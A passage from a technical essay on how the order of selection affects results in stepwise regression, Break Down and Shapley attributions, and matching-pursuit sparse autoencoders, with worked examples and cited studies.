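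This is close to crowding out, but each subsample changes the data as well as the order of removal. A cleaner test would keep triglycerides in the model on the full dataset and check whether the search then dropped diabetes. The low joint frequency is still much better evidence than low separate frequencies would be, because a weak variable with no near-duplicate and a strong variable that is often replaced by one can both have low inclusion frequencies.

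### Noise and inflated weights

Much of the older criticism of stepwise regression concerns a different fault, which is that it selects variables unrelated to the target. Derksen and Keselman (1992), in *Backward, forward and stepwise automated subset selection algorithms*, simulated data in which they knew which variables were real and which were noise. Between 20% and 74% of the variables in the final models were noise, and the models usually contained fewer than half of the real ones. Flack and Chang (1987), in *Frequency of Selecting Noise Variables in Subset Regression Analysis*, also found that a large share of the selected variables was noise, especially when there were many candidates relative to the number of observations.

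False discoveries can occur even without correlated candidates or an unlucky order. If twenty independent noise variables are each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false discovery is 64%, regardless of the order of testing. Consistent with this, Derksen and Keselman found that the number of noise variables in the model depended on the number of candidates.

They also found that how often the real variables were selected depended on how strongly the candidates were correlated. Crowding out would produce this result, but so would a loss of precision. When two variables nearly always move together, the data contain few cases that show what each does alone, so an analyst who puts both into one regression without a search will also struggle to detect them. In the invented pair, x2 has a t statistic of only 1.1 when x1 is also in the regression, regardless of the order in which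 they entered. Because of this uncertainty, the search keeps only one of the two.

Selection also inflates the weights of the variables it keeps. A variable with a modest true effect passes the threshold mainly in samples where chance has made its effect look large, so its average weight in those samples is too high. In the Austrian data, Wallisch and colleagues estimated that the weight for diabetes was about 45% too large when it was selected, compared with about 1% for age. In their simulations, a noise variable that was selected had on average about twice the weight that the full regression gave it. The same bias would occur with a single candidate and a single test, so it is not an order effect either, but it can add to one when a selected variable also takes on the effect of a competing variable that was left out.

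With enough candidate variables, stepwise regression can produce a nearly useless model. *Variable selection for inferential models with relatively high-dimensional data* (Lima, Davies and colleagues, 2020) models income from lamb sales on 408 British sheep farms, starting with 337 variables. Backward elimination kept 265 of them. The resulting model explained 95% of the variation in income on the farms used to fit it, but only 28% in cross-validation, on farms held out of the fitting. It failed because it fit noise; few variables were crowded out, since most were kept.

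### Changing only the direction of the search

Comparing forward selection with backward elimination on one dataset comes closer to isolating the effect of order, because the data stay fixed. *Variable selection methods for multiple regressions* (Reid, Tran and colleagues, 2017) used records of 84,135 cardiac surgery patients to predict death within 30 days, and both methods selected the same 21 variables. A dataset that large resolves most near-ties between variables, so the agreement is weak evidence that the two methods would agree on smaller datasets.

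Morozova, Levina and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of subset selection methods in linear regression*, used a more typical amount of data, from a survey of 811 people in St Petersburg who injected drugs. They looked for correlates of self-rated health among 44 variables, many of them related to one another. They ran both forward selection and backward elimination under three stopping rules.

| Stopping rule | Backward elimination | Forward selection |
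|---|---|---|
| AIC, a mild penalty on list length | 29 variables | 27 variables |
| Likelihood ratio test at the 5% level | 18 variables | 19 variables |
| BIC, a heavier penalty on list length | 13 variables | 11 variables |

Reversing the search direction changed the length of the list by one or two variables, and Morozova and colleagues describe the resulting models as very similar. Changing the stopping rule more than doubled the length. But when they repeated the searches on 2,000 bootstrap samples, the lists were unstable in both directions. Under BIC, only two of the 13 variables (15%) that backward elimination had chosen were selected in more than 90% of the samples. Some variables left off the published list were selected more often than some that were on it, by 23 percentage points for backward elimination and 32 for forward selection.

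In the invented pair, forward selection and backward elimination agree on a fragile answer. With correlations of exactly 0.60 and 0.58 in a sample of 100, forward selection reports only x1. Backward elimination starts with both variables and drops x2 because of its low t statistic, so it also reports only x1. Both would report x2 if a few rows had come out differently. Agreement between the two methods therefore tests only for order effects that depend on where the search starts. It cannot detect when the same accident of sampling leads both methods to favor one variable early.

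Apparent effects of direction can also come from a difference in selection threshold, so a fair comparison of directions has to hold the threshold constant. *Determining relative importance of variables in developing and validating predictive models* compares forward, backward and combined stepwise selection on bootstrap samples from a medical dataset with seven predictors. All three methods ranked the predictors in the same order of inclusion frequency, but forward selection chose the weakest predictor, an enlarged liver, about 50% of the time, while the other two chose it about 30% of the time. That variable's average p-value was above 5% under forward selection and below 5% under the other two methods, which suggests that forward selection used a looser threshold.

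### Why the list jumps

Breiman (1996), in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, traced the instability to choosing a subset of variables, whether or not the search is greedy. He calls a method unstable if a small change in the data can cause a large change in the models it produces. Subset selection is unstable in this sense because changing a single case can be enough to change the subset substantially.

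The reason is easiest to see when the candidates are uncorrelated. Each variable's weight can then be estimated separately, and the best list of a given length contains the variables with the largest weights. Choosing a list therefore sets a cutoff, with weights above it kept at full value and weights below it set to zero. If a variable's weight is close to the cutoff, a tiny change in the data can add it to the model or remove it. Ridge regression, Breiman's example of a stable method, keeps every variable and shrinks the weights. In the uncorrelated case it divides them all by the same number, so a small change in the data changes the model only slightly.

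Greedy selection does not cause the list to change between samples in this example. When candidates are uncorrelated, accepting one variable never changes what another can add, so forward selection finds the best list at every length. Greedy selection also makes no difference at the first step of any search, because forward selection and exhaustive search are the same procedure when the list has room for only one variable. Both therefore have the same 29% chance of naming x2.

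The lasso can have the same problem, even though it does not add variables one at a time and freeze them. It fits all the weights together while penalising the sum of their absolute sizes, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, prove that a method cannot be both sparse and algorithmically stable, and conclude that the lasso is not stable. For example, if two candidate variables are identical, an arbitrarily small change in the data can change which one a sparse method keeps. In the data from St Petersburg, Morozova and colleagues found that the lasso, like the stepwise methods, left out some variables that had higher inclusion frequencies than others it kept. The adaptive lasso, a variant that penalises each variable by a different amount, did not.

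If forward selection chooses a different list of variables on a new sample, that is weak evidence of an order effect, because an exhaustive search might have changed its list as well. Forward selection adds persistence because, unlike an exhaustive search, it cannot drop a variable it chose early. This added effect can't be measured from the greedy method's inclusion frequencies alone. One would have to run both searches on the same resamples and count how much more often the greedy list changes.

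### Stable predictions from unstable lists

The standard defence of stepwise regression is that the list of selected variables matters less than the predictions. The best evidence for this comes from the simulations by Hastie and colleagues mentioned earlier, later published as *Best Subset, Forward Stepwise, or Lasso?* Bertsimas, King and Mazumder had found that exhaustive search predicted clearly better than forward selection. Hastie and colleagues tested whether this held under more realistic conditions and found the two methods about equally accurate.

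They simulated problems with 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates, using ten noise levels and three levels of correlation between neighbouring candidates (0, 0.35 and 0.7). They chose the length of each method's list by its accuracy on a separate validation dataset. The disadvantage of forward selection then disappeared, because it had come from Bertsimas and colleagues setting the list length by AIC instead of validation. Neither method was the best overall. The lasso usually beat both when the data were noisy, and a modified lasso that shrinks the weights less did as well as any method in nearly every setting.

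The comparison favors forward selection in some respects. Hastie and colleagues gave the exhaustive search three minutes per list length, then took the best list it had found. With 100 candidates, the software could prove that its answer was the best for about 18 of the 50 lengths. With 1,000 candidates, it could do so for fewer than two, one of which was the trivial list of a single variable. In the largest problems, therefore, forward selection was matching an unfinished search. The highest correlation between candidates was 0.7, well below the 0.9 at which x2 disappears from the invented example. The researchers also measured accuracy rather than whether the methods found the right variables, and they acknowledge that measuring the latter might give different results.

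These reservations matter little for prediction, because an analyst with 1,000 candidates faces the same limits on computing time. On average, forward selection took less than a second to produce its lists for 100 candidates, while the exhaustive search took about two hours.

The same thing happens in real data from sheep farms. Lima and colleagues applied ten selection methods, and the final models had between two and 335 variables. One method used five variables and had an average error of £64.10 an acre in cross-validation. Another used 42 and had an average error of £64.60. Backward elimination and ridge regression fitted poorly and kept most of the candidate variables. The other eight models had only two variables in common, the type of housing and the number of animals on the pasture. A regression on those two alone explained 65% of the variation in cross-validation.

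Beyond those two, the methods disagreed sharply. Across 500 bootstrap samples, some variables had inclusion frequencies above 90% under one method and below 10% under another. This comparison covers only the eight methods that remained after the exclusion, so it doesn't measure how stepwise regression behaves. The disagreement also isn't an order effect, since the methods differ in their penalties and in how many variables they tend to select. But it shows that a high inclusion frequency can reflect the method used as much as the importance of the variable. A method that always resolves a near-tie in the same way will give the winning variable a high inclusion frequency.

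Lima and colleagues suggest trusting variables that several methods select consistently. This works well for the two leading variables but less well for correlated alternatives, because a pair like diabetes and triglycerides can split the selections so that neither is chosen often enough to count as stable. A regression on the 24 variables that were stable under at least one method explained 70% of the variation in cross-validation, the highest figure in the study. That figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers used all the farms to choose the 24 variables before testing the regression.

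Breiman's simulations limit the defence in another way, because unstable selection can reduce accuracy as well as change which variables are chosen. With 60 cases and 30 candidate variables, Breiman measured how much error an analyst adds by having to estimate the best length of the list from the data. On a scale where unavoidable noise contributes 60, this added 10.5 for forward selection and 3.6 for ridge regression. Breiman then removed one case at a time from one of the datasets and used forward selection to build a six-variable model from the remaining 59. The 60 resulting models fitted the data about equally well, but their true errors varied about ten times as much as their fit did.

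Averaging the predictions of models fitted to many slightly altered copies of the data cut the loss from 10.5 to 4.9. The averaged model was more stable, but it generally used many more than six variables, so it lacked the short list that made the method attractive as an explanation.

Hastie's and Breiman's results are compatible, because forward selection can predict as well as exhaustive search while both lose accuracy to instability. The success of the lasso in noisy data suggests that both methods do lose accuracy this way. Neither result implies that the selected variables are the right ones. Chen, Taeb and Bühlmann (2020) explain the theoretical reason in *A Look at Robustness and Stability of ℓ1- versus ℓ0-Regularization*. Exhaustive search can achieve the best possible rate of prediction error without any assumption about how the candidates are correlated. But when there are more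 candidates than observations, many different sets of weights fit the data equally well, so finding the true weights always requires such an assumption.

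## Dividing credit for a single prediction in sequence

Stepwise regression explains a target across a whole dataset. Many explanations of learned systems address only why the system gave one output, such as one passenger's predicted chance of survival. Because the system is already trained, an analyst can reorder the inputs while everything else stays fixed, which makes an order effect much easier to isolate than in regression.

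### Break Down, one input at a time

Staniak and Biecek (2018), in *Explanations of model predictions with live and breakDown packages*, introduced a method of this kind called Break Down:

1. Average the model's predictions over all the rows of a dataset.
2. Choose an input, set it in every row to the value it has in the case at hand, and average the predictions again.
3. Credit the input with the change in the average.
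4. Leave that input fixed and repeat with another, until none remain.

If v(S) is the average prediction over all rows when the inputs in S are fixed to the case's values, the next input j gets the credit v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S). Once every input is fixed, all the rows are copies of the case, so the credits add up exactly to the difference between the case's prediction and the starting average.

Staniak and Biecek choose the order greedily, in one of two directions. The step-up version starts with nothing fixed and fixes the input that moves the average furthest. The step-down version starts with everything fixed and releases the input whose release changes the prediction least. These closely resemble forward selection and backward elimination.

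Their example is a red wine that a model with 11 chemical inputs rates at 5.03, against an average of 5.61. Step-up gives alcohol a credit of −0.32 and volatile acidity −0.19. Step-down orders the inputs differently but gives very similar credits. An additive model, whose output is a sum of separate effects, would always produce this agreement, because each input adds the same amount whatever else is fixed. But two orders are a small sample. Step-up gives sulphates a credit of −0.07, while the average over all orders is −0.19.

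### When either input would be enough

*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) works through the example of a model that outputs 1 if either of two inputs is on, in a case where both are on. If each input is on half the time, independently of the other, the average prediction is 3/4. Fixing the first input as on raises the average to 1, so that input gets a credit of 1/4. Fixing the second then changes nothing, so it gets zero. If the second input is fixed first, the credits are swapped.

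Crowding out occurs here without any correlation in the data, because the overlap is in what the model computes, as with redundant connections in a network.

The greedy score doesn't determine which input should go first. If the inputs are on with probabilities p and q, fixing either one adds (1 − p)(1 − q), so they tie for any p and q. If the software breaks ties by column order, step-up fixes the first column first and gives it all the credit. Step-down releases the first column first, finds no change, and gives all the credit to the second.

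Štrumbelj and Kononenko used the example to criticize an older approach that hides one input at a time. The output stays at 1 whichever input is hidden, so both appear irrelevant. A motor insurance model in *Conditional expectation network for SHAP* (2023) shows a similar effect. Dropping one input at a time gives the smallest scores to Density and Area, which are nearly collinear. But when these two come last in a sequence, whichever enters first contributes more than vehicle power or fuel type would in that position, so the model needs one of them but not both.

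### Looking for interactions first

Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. *Break-down Plots for Interactions (iBreak-down Plots)*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with survival counts from the *Titanic*. The survival rate was 20.5% among male passengers, 13.5% among those in second class, 40.7% among boys of 16 or under, and 91.7% among boys in second class. If class comes first, second class contributes −7.0 percentage points and being a boy contributes +78.2. If age comes first, being a boy contributes +20.2 points and second class +51.0. Only 12 boys were in second class, but both orders use the same counts, so sampling error can't explain why the effect of second class changes sign.

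Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, found the same reversal in a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The forest predicted a 96% chance of survival for a two-year-old boy in second class. Break Down attributed −7 points to his class in one order and +48 in another. Other popular methods also gave conflicting results. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the case, gave class a slightly negative weight, while SHAP, which averages over orders, gave it +24 points.

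They also proposed measuring an explanation's uncertainty by running Break Down on many random orders of the inputs and plotting the spread of each input's credits. The model, data and passenger stay the same, so the spread comes entirely from the order.

Their method, iBreakDown, is meant to find the interactions before dividing the credit. It measures the effect of each input alone and of each pair together, starting from the average prediction. A pair's interaction score is its joint effect minus the two separate effects. The method then ranks inputs and interactions by absolute size and works down the list, accepting an item only if none of its inputs belongs to an item already accepted. It computes credits in that order, treating each accepted pair as one item. For the two-year-old, age and class together get +53.5 points.

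The search is still greedy, so an early choice can exclude alternatives. The textbook chapter applies it to an eight-year-old boy in first class. Age has the largest score, 0.270, and enters alone. The interaction between fare and class enters next, at −0.231. The interactions of age with fare (−0.164) and with class (−0.100) are then excluded, although both are larger in magnitude than most of the items that enter.

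In the either-input model, the interaction score is 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/4, the same size as the score of each input alone. If iBreakDown breaks the tie in favor of the pair, it correctly gives the two inputs joint credit. If it favors a single input, it gives the same result as Break Down.

Gosiewska and Biecek ran iBreakDown on 5,600 predictions from four kinds of model on 28 datasets to see how common interactions are. They report that about 71% of the explanations contained an interaction, but the counts in their tables add up to 36%. iBreakDown also reported interactions in 205 of 1,400 explanations of models built from single-split trees, even though such models are additive by design. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute these to correlations in the data. Another possible cause is that such classifiers are additive in log-odds, not in probabilities. Either way, an interaction found by iBreakDown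 needs checking, particularly because the procedure includes no significance test.

### Choosing a set of relevant inputs

Sometimes an explanation only has to list the relevant inputs. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, build such a list with a form of forward selection they call Greedy. They score a set of inputs by the size of the smallest change that makes the model predict a different class. One criterion allows changes only to inputs outside the set, and a good set makes the necessary change large. The other allows changes only to inputs inside the set, and a good set makes the necessary change small.

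In the either-input model, the two criteria give different sets. Holding one input on fixes the output whatever the other's value, so by the first criterion one input is a perfect set and the other adds nothing. By the second criterion, the set must contain both inputs, because both have to be switched off to change the output. A search that tests inputs one at a time therefore finds no progress from either, just as forward selection found none in Miller's four-row dataset.

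Hsieh and colleagues therefore developed Greedy-AS, which scores an input by its average gain when it joins the set along with a random group of other unchosen inputs. They compared it with plain Greedy and with One-Step Banzhaf, which does the averaging only once and ranks the inputs by the result. The table gives each method's scores on handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (ImageNet), averaged over 100 examples and summed over a range of set sizes.

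| | Greedy | One-Step Banzhaf | Greedy-AS | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, change outside the set (higher is better) | 83.57 | 86.37 | 98.01 | 64.44 |
| Digits, change inside the set (lower is better) | 171.56 | 83.59 | 82.81 | 193.75 |
| Photographs, change outside the set (higher is better) | 21.16 | 24.54 | 31.62 | 17.98 |
| Photographs, change inside the set (lower is better) | 58.45 | 47.07 | 43.97 | 56.11 |

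Plain Greedy is the weakest of the three methods on every measure, and on one it does worse than a random ranking. Hsieh and colleagues attribute this to its ignoring correlations between features. Scoring each input without accounting for related inputs seems to be a larger problem than choosing in sequence, since Greedy-AS also chooses in sequence and beats the one-pass ranking.

The comparison changes the scoring rule, not the order, so it doesn't measure an order effect. To save time, the greedy searches added the top 5% of the inputs at each step. Two near-duplicate pixels can then enter together, before either has lowered the other's score, so there may be less crowding out than in a search that adds strictly one input at a time.

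### Averaging over every order

If the credit depends on the order, an obvious remedy is to try every order and take the average. The result is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains of a coalition among its members. For p inputs it is

φ_j = (1/p!) · Σ [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all p! orders and S contains the inputs that come before j. Gosiewska and Biecek prove that this is the average of Break Down's credits. In the either-input model, each input gets 1/4 in one order and zero in the other. Its Shapley value is therefore 1/8, or half of the total change.

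The Shapley value is the only division that meets four conditions: the credits add up to the total change, inputs with identical influence get equal credit, an input that never makes a difference gets none, and the credits for a sum of two models are the sums of the separate credits. Break Down violates the second condition here.

Eleven inputs can be ordered in 39,916,800 ways, but an input's credit depends only on which inputs came before it, not on their order, so the calculation involves only 2,048 possible sets. With many inputs, there are too many sets to evaluate, so software usually evaluates only a sample. The R package described in *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, another textbook chapter, uses 25 random orders by default, so the credit still depends somewhat on which orders are drawn.

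In 1980 Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed the same idea for regression, splitting R² among the variables by averaging each one's gain over all orders of entry. For the invented pair used earlier, this gives 0.196 to x1 and 0.172 to x2, so x2 receives 47% of the credit even though forward selection leaves it out.

### What equal shares leave out

Averaging removes the dependence on one arbitrary order but also discards information. An example compares the either-input model with a model that outputs 1 only if both inputs are on. Both inputs are again on, but the starting point is now the output with both off, which is 0 for both models.

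| Model | Credit when read first | Credit when read second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either input is enough | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both inputs are necessary | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The two models get identical explanations, although switching off one input leaves the first model's output unchanged and reverses the second's. Plotting the spread of credits over orders doesn't distinguish them, because each input gets 1 in half of the orders and 0 in the other half under both models. To tell the models apart, a reader would have to know the input's position in the order for each credit.

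Averaging over orders can also cancel credits of opposite sign. For the eight-year-old in first class, fare alone raises the average prediction by 0.143 and class alone by 0.185, but their Shapley values are only 0.014 and 0.025. The credit for each feature changes sign with the order, and the textbook chapter advises caution in reading the two separately.

Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, object that an input can have a positive Shapley value even when the other inputs make it redundant. In their example, X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3, and only X3 directly influences the target. Once X3 is known, X1 and X2 add no information about the target, yet the Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6. They propose taking each input's minimum contribution over all orders instead of its average, which gives 0, 0 and 1. This works when a single smallest set of inputs carries all the information.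 The either-input model has two such sets, so the minimum is zero for both inputs, the same wrong answer that hiding one input at a time gave.

A more informative explanation would list the alternatives. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) defines part of an input as sufficient if it alone ensures the predicted label. The either-input model has two minimal sufficient sets, one for each input, while the model that needs both has a single set containing both inputs. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a single logical formula can express all the minimal sets.

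However, many methods report only one possible explanation, so order affects the result again. The procedure in *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) starts with all the inputs and removes them one at a time, keeping those whose removal could change the class. In the either-input model, it removes whichever input it tests first and reports the other. *New Polynomial Classes for Logic-Based Abduction* (2011) notes the same dependence on order in a purely logical setting, where all possible results are equally good explanations.

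### Filling in the absent inputs

Every credit so far depends on how the inputs not yet fixed are filled in. Independent filling draws their values from the data without regard to the fixed inputs, while conditional filling draws them from cases that match the fixed inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that the two are equivalent only when the inputs are independent of each other. A method's published formula can differ from what the method computes. Staniak and Biecek define Break Down with a conditional average, but their estimate copies the fixed values into every row, which is independent filling.

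*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives an example in which the choice matters. A model outputs x1 and ignores x2. Suppose that each input is on half the time, that they match in 90% of cases, and that both are on in the case to explain. With independent filling, x1 gets the whole change of 0.5 in either order. With conditional filling, fixing x2 first raises the average prediction from 0.5 to 0.9, because x1 is then probably on too. That order gives x2 a credit of 0.4 and x1 only 0.1. The Shapley values are 0.2 for x2 and 0.3 for x1, so an input that the model never uses gets 40% of the credit. Conditional filling also creates an order effect in an additive model, which independent filling never does.

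The paper calls such values misleading, and *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) credits Sundararajan and Najmi with an earlier version of the objection. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) defends both approaches. Conditional values can reveal hidden dependencies between inputs, while independent ones describe the function that the model computes, which is usually the aim when explaining a learned system. However, independent filling can create cases such as a first-class passenger with a third-class fare, where the model's output may be arbitrary because its training data contained nothing similar.

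Some analysts impose an order by averaging only over sequences in which certain inputs come before others. *Paris as a 15-Minute City* (2026) does this for a model of how people travel. Placing the number of cars early raised its credit, which suggests that the ordinary average had given some of that credit to correlated inputs. The credit for owning a bicycle hardly changed. The paper uses these shifts to test how sensitive the explanation is to the assumed order, and does not claim that they identify causes.

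## Choosing dictionary atoms one at a time

Break Down divides a prediction among inputs that already have names, such as age or fare. A layer of a neural network computes an activation, a list of numbers for each word or image patch, which has no ready-made parts of this kind. A dictionary supplies the parts as a set of directions called atoms. Each atom has as many numbers as the activation and is scaled to length 1. An analyst explains an activation by writing it as a weighted sum of a few atoms. The list of weights, nearly all of them zero, is called a sparse code.

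Dictionaries usually have many more atoms than the activation has dimensions, so the atoms overlap and the same activation has infinitely many codes. As with choosing regression variables, finding the best code of a given length is NP-hard in general (Tropp, *Greed is Good*, 2004). This section assumes a fixed dictionary, and the next covers how training shapes one.

### Matching pursuit

An atom's score is its inner product with the signal, ⟨x, d⟩, which is found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Mallat and Zhang introduced the following greedy search, matching pursuit, to signal processing in 1993.

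1. Set the residual r equal to the signal x.
2. Find the atom d with the largest inner product with r, ignoring the sign.
3. Add ⟨r, d⟩ to that atom's weight in the code.
4. Subtract ⟨r, d⟩·d from r.
5. Repeat from step 2 until r is small enough or the code is long enough.

Statisticians already had the same procedure under another name, and a later section describes an agent modelled on it that looks for behavioural tendencies.

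Once atom i has entered, the score of any other atom j becomes

⟨x, d_j⟩ − ⟨x, d_i⟩⟨d_i, d_j⟩

This is the numerator of the gain formula for regression, with the overlap between atoms in place of the correlation between variables. If the two atoms are orthogonal (their inner product is zero), choosing the first does not change the second atom's score.

Orthogonal matching pursuit changes steps 3 and 4. After each choice, it refits the weights of all the chosen atoms together by least squares, then recalculates the residual. The residual is then orthogonal to every chosen atom, so the search never picks the same one twice. In the plain version, the residual is orthogonal only to the latest atom, so the search can pick an earlier atom again to correct its weight. Both versions can change a chosen atom's weight, but neither has a step for replacing that atom with another.

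### A composite atom that wins first

Take the atoms a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (1, 1)/√2. Atom c is an equal mixture of a and b, as an atom for "red car" might be in a dictionary that also has atoms for "red" and "car". The signal is (1, 0.8), which equals a + 0.8b. Plain matching pursuit decomposes it as follows.

| Step | Residual | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
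| 1 | (1, 0.8) | 1 | 0.8 | 1.27 | c |
| 2 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | a (tied with b) |
| 3 | (0, −0.1) | 0 | −0.1 | −0.07 | b |

The result is 1.27c + 0.1a − 0.1b, which uses three atoms where a and b alone would have been exact. If a is forced in first, b scores 0.8 at the next step against 0.57 for c, and the search finishes with the right two atoms. Only the first choice differs, so the order of selection causes the third atom. A looser stopping rule makes the result worse, because the composite c alone accounts for 99% of the signal's squared length and a search that stops at 95% would report only c.

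Orthogonal matching pursuit also starts with c. It then adds a or b, which are tied, and refits the weights to get 1.13c + 0.2a or 1.41c − 0.2b. Both codes are exact and as short as the code with a and b, but they include c and leave out one of the two atoms that produced the signal.

Basis pursuit, a non-greedy alternative, also selects c, so greed is not the only reason for that choice. It chooses the exact code with the smallest sum of absolute weights, and that sum is 1.33 for c with a and 1.8 for a with b. Any two of the three atoms can reproduce the signal, so we cannot tell from the signal alone which two produced it.

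This ambiguity disappears if every atom has a third coordinate, so that a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and c = (2, 2, 1)/3, and the signal is (1, 0.8, 0). The only exact code then uses a and b, and basis pursuit finds it. Orthogonal matching pursuit still starts with c, which scores 1.2, and then adds a. This pair leaves 8% of the signal's squared length unexplained. At the third step it adds b, and refitting reduces the weight of c to zero. Refitting can therefore undo a bad first choice, but here only if the method can select one more atom than the correct code contains.

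### When the first choice is safe

Tropp gives an exact test for whether this can happen. The test approximates each atom outside the correct code as closely as possible by a weighted sum of the atoms inside it. If the absolute values of these weights add up to less than 1 for every outside atom, orthogonal matching pursuit finds the correct atoms whatever their weights in the signal. In the three-coordinate example, the best approximation to c is 0.67a + 0.67b, so the sum is 1.33 and the test fails. Whenever the test fails and the correct code is the only one of its length, the search will choose a wrong first atom for some signal made from the code's atoms.

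The correct atoms are seldom known beforehand, so Tropp also derives a condition that depends only on the dictionary. If a signal is a sum of K atoms, the search is sure to recover them when

K < ½(1 + 1/μ)

where μ, the coherence, is the largest overlap between any two atoms, ignoring the sign. In the two-coordinate example μ is 0.71 and the limit is 1.2, so only one-atom signals are sure to be recovered. Basis pursuit succeeds under the same condition, which means that a greedy search costs nothing there.

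Dictionaries for language models are far outside this safe region. Each activation in Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, consists of 2,304 numbers. By a lower bound that Tropp quotes, any 32,768 atoms in that space have a coherence of at least 0.020, so the guarantee covers at most 25 atoms. Researchers have trained dictionaries of about this size on Gemma-2-2b that use 85 and 265 atoms per activation.

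The search can still succeed beyond this limit, because the condition covers the worst case and depends only on the most similar pair of atoms. Tropp's sharper version adds up one atom's overlaps with several others. For one dictionary of decaying pulses, where neighbouring atoms overlap by 0.2, the simple condition guarantees success for signals made of up to two atoms, while the sharper one guarantees it for any number.

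Real activations are rarely exact sums of a few atoms. For approximate codes, Tropp guarantees that if no atom's overlaps with any K others add up to more than a third, the greedy error is at most √(1 + 6K) times the best possible. With ten atoms, that factor is about 8. As in regression, the bound doesn't determine which atoms the code will include.

### Turning the loop into an encoder

A standard sparse autoencoder computes its code in one pass. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a learned matrix, then uses a simple rule to choose which weights to keep, such as the k largest (TopK), and sets the rest to zero. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) replaces this pass with matching pursuit and calls the result an MP-SAE, which has no separate encoder matrix. At each step, the network takes the inner product of every atom with the residual and subtracts the contribution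 of the atom with the largest one. The final code sums each atom's weights over all the steps. Training adjusts the atoms through the whole loop to reduce the final residual.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) is the same team's companion study on handwritten digits. The classical algorithm ignores the sign when it picks the largest score, but the algorithm as printed in this study keeps it, so it chooses an atom with a score of zero over one with a negative score. In the two-coordinate example, this version chooses c and then a, leaving a residual of (0, −0.1). The highest score is then a's zero, so further steps change nothing. The study's convergence theorem, taken from Mallat and Zhang, relies on ignoring the sign. A trained dictionary can avoid the problem by learning an extra atom that points the opposite way.

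### The case for working in sequence

The argument for the MP-SAE starts from earlier findings that networks tend to represent a general concept and its special cases in orthogonal directions, while concepts at the same level may overlap. *From Flat to Hierarchical* calls a dictionary conditionally orthogonal if ⟨d_i, d_j⟩ = 0 whenever atoms i and j belong to different levels, with no restriction within a level. For example, the atom for "animal" would be orthogonal to the one for "dog", but the atoms for "dog" and "cat" could overlap.

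By the score formula, choosing "animal" first then doesn't change the score of "dog", so the order of the levels is harmless. The subtraction matters only within a level. Suppose "dog" and "cat" overlap by 0.6 and an activation contains "dog" with a weight of 1.5 and no "cat". "Cat" first scores 0.9, which a one-pass encoder must learn to suppress. Subtracting "dog" reduces that score to zero. Crowding out "cat" is right here, because an animal can't be both. But if a picture shows a dog and a cat, each with a weight of 1, crowding out gives the wrong weights. The atom chosen first gets 1.6 and the other gets 0.64, unless later steps or a refit correct them.

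The loop guarantees only that the residual is orthogonal to the atom just chosen. The next atom may still overlap heavily with that one, as a does with c.

The team tested the idea on artificial data with 20 known concepts arranged in two levels, with concepts at different levels orthogonal to each other. Concepts with the same parent never occurred together, and the overlap between them ranged from 0 to 0.9. At overlaps of 0 and 0.3, the MP-SAE recovered the atoms and their weights, while in two standard types of SAE the atoms for specific concepts shifted towards their parents. A Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested portions of its dictionary to work alone so that general features come first, sometimes avoided this shift but distorted the relations between siblings. At 0.6, the MP-SAE recovered only part of the structure. At 0.9, every method did worse, and the MP-SAE selected only one child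 per parent.

That last result resembles crowding out, but nearly identical siblings that never occur together can share one atom with little added error, so training, rather than the search, may have caused it. The test also suited the MP-SAE, because the data had exactly the geometry it was designed for and because it could keep selecting atoms until the residual was almost gone or its set of atoms stopped changing, while the other methods had to keep to the true average of 1.36 active concepts.

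On four vision models, with dictionaries of 25 atoms for every number in the activation, the MP-SAE explained more of the variance than standard SAEs did at similar code lengths. Its atoms overlapped more across the whole dictionary, but the ones it chose for any one input overlapped less. Its error also kept falling when it took extra steps beyond the code length used in training, whereas TopK SAEs got worse when given more atoms than they had trained with. These are advantages for reconstruction, and whether they carry over to explanation depends on what the atoms mean.

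### Better reconstruction, worse features

In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) trained MP-SAEs with about 32,000 atoms on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2b and compared them with two other types of SAE at the same code lengths, 85 and 265 atoms. The MP-SAEs reconstructed the activations best in every case. They did notably worse on sparse probing, which measures how well the weights of one or a few atoms predict whether a text has some property, such as being in a given language. They also took around 24 hours to train, compared with about two for a standard SAE.

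The most surprising result was that the MP-SAEs had much more feature absorption than the standard types, although the MP-SAE had avoided this fault on the 20 artificial concepts. In absorption, the atom for a general feature stays off because the atom for a more specific one has taken over its contribution. Chanin suggests that absorption is a way to reconstruct more with fewer atoms, and that a more flexible encoder is better at exploiting it.

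Chanin calls the comparison "not a rigorous analysis", and its sparse probing result is more secure than its absorption result. Chanin (2026) audited the usual tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found this version of sparse probing the most dependable. Repeated runs on the same SAE varied by only about 0.2%. The audit did not cover the absorption test.

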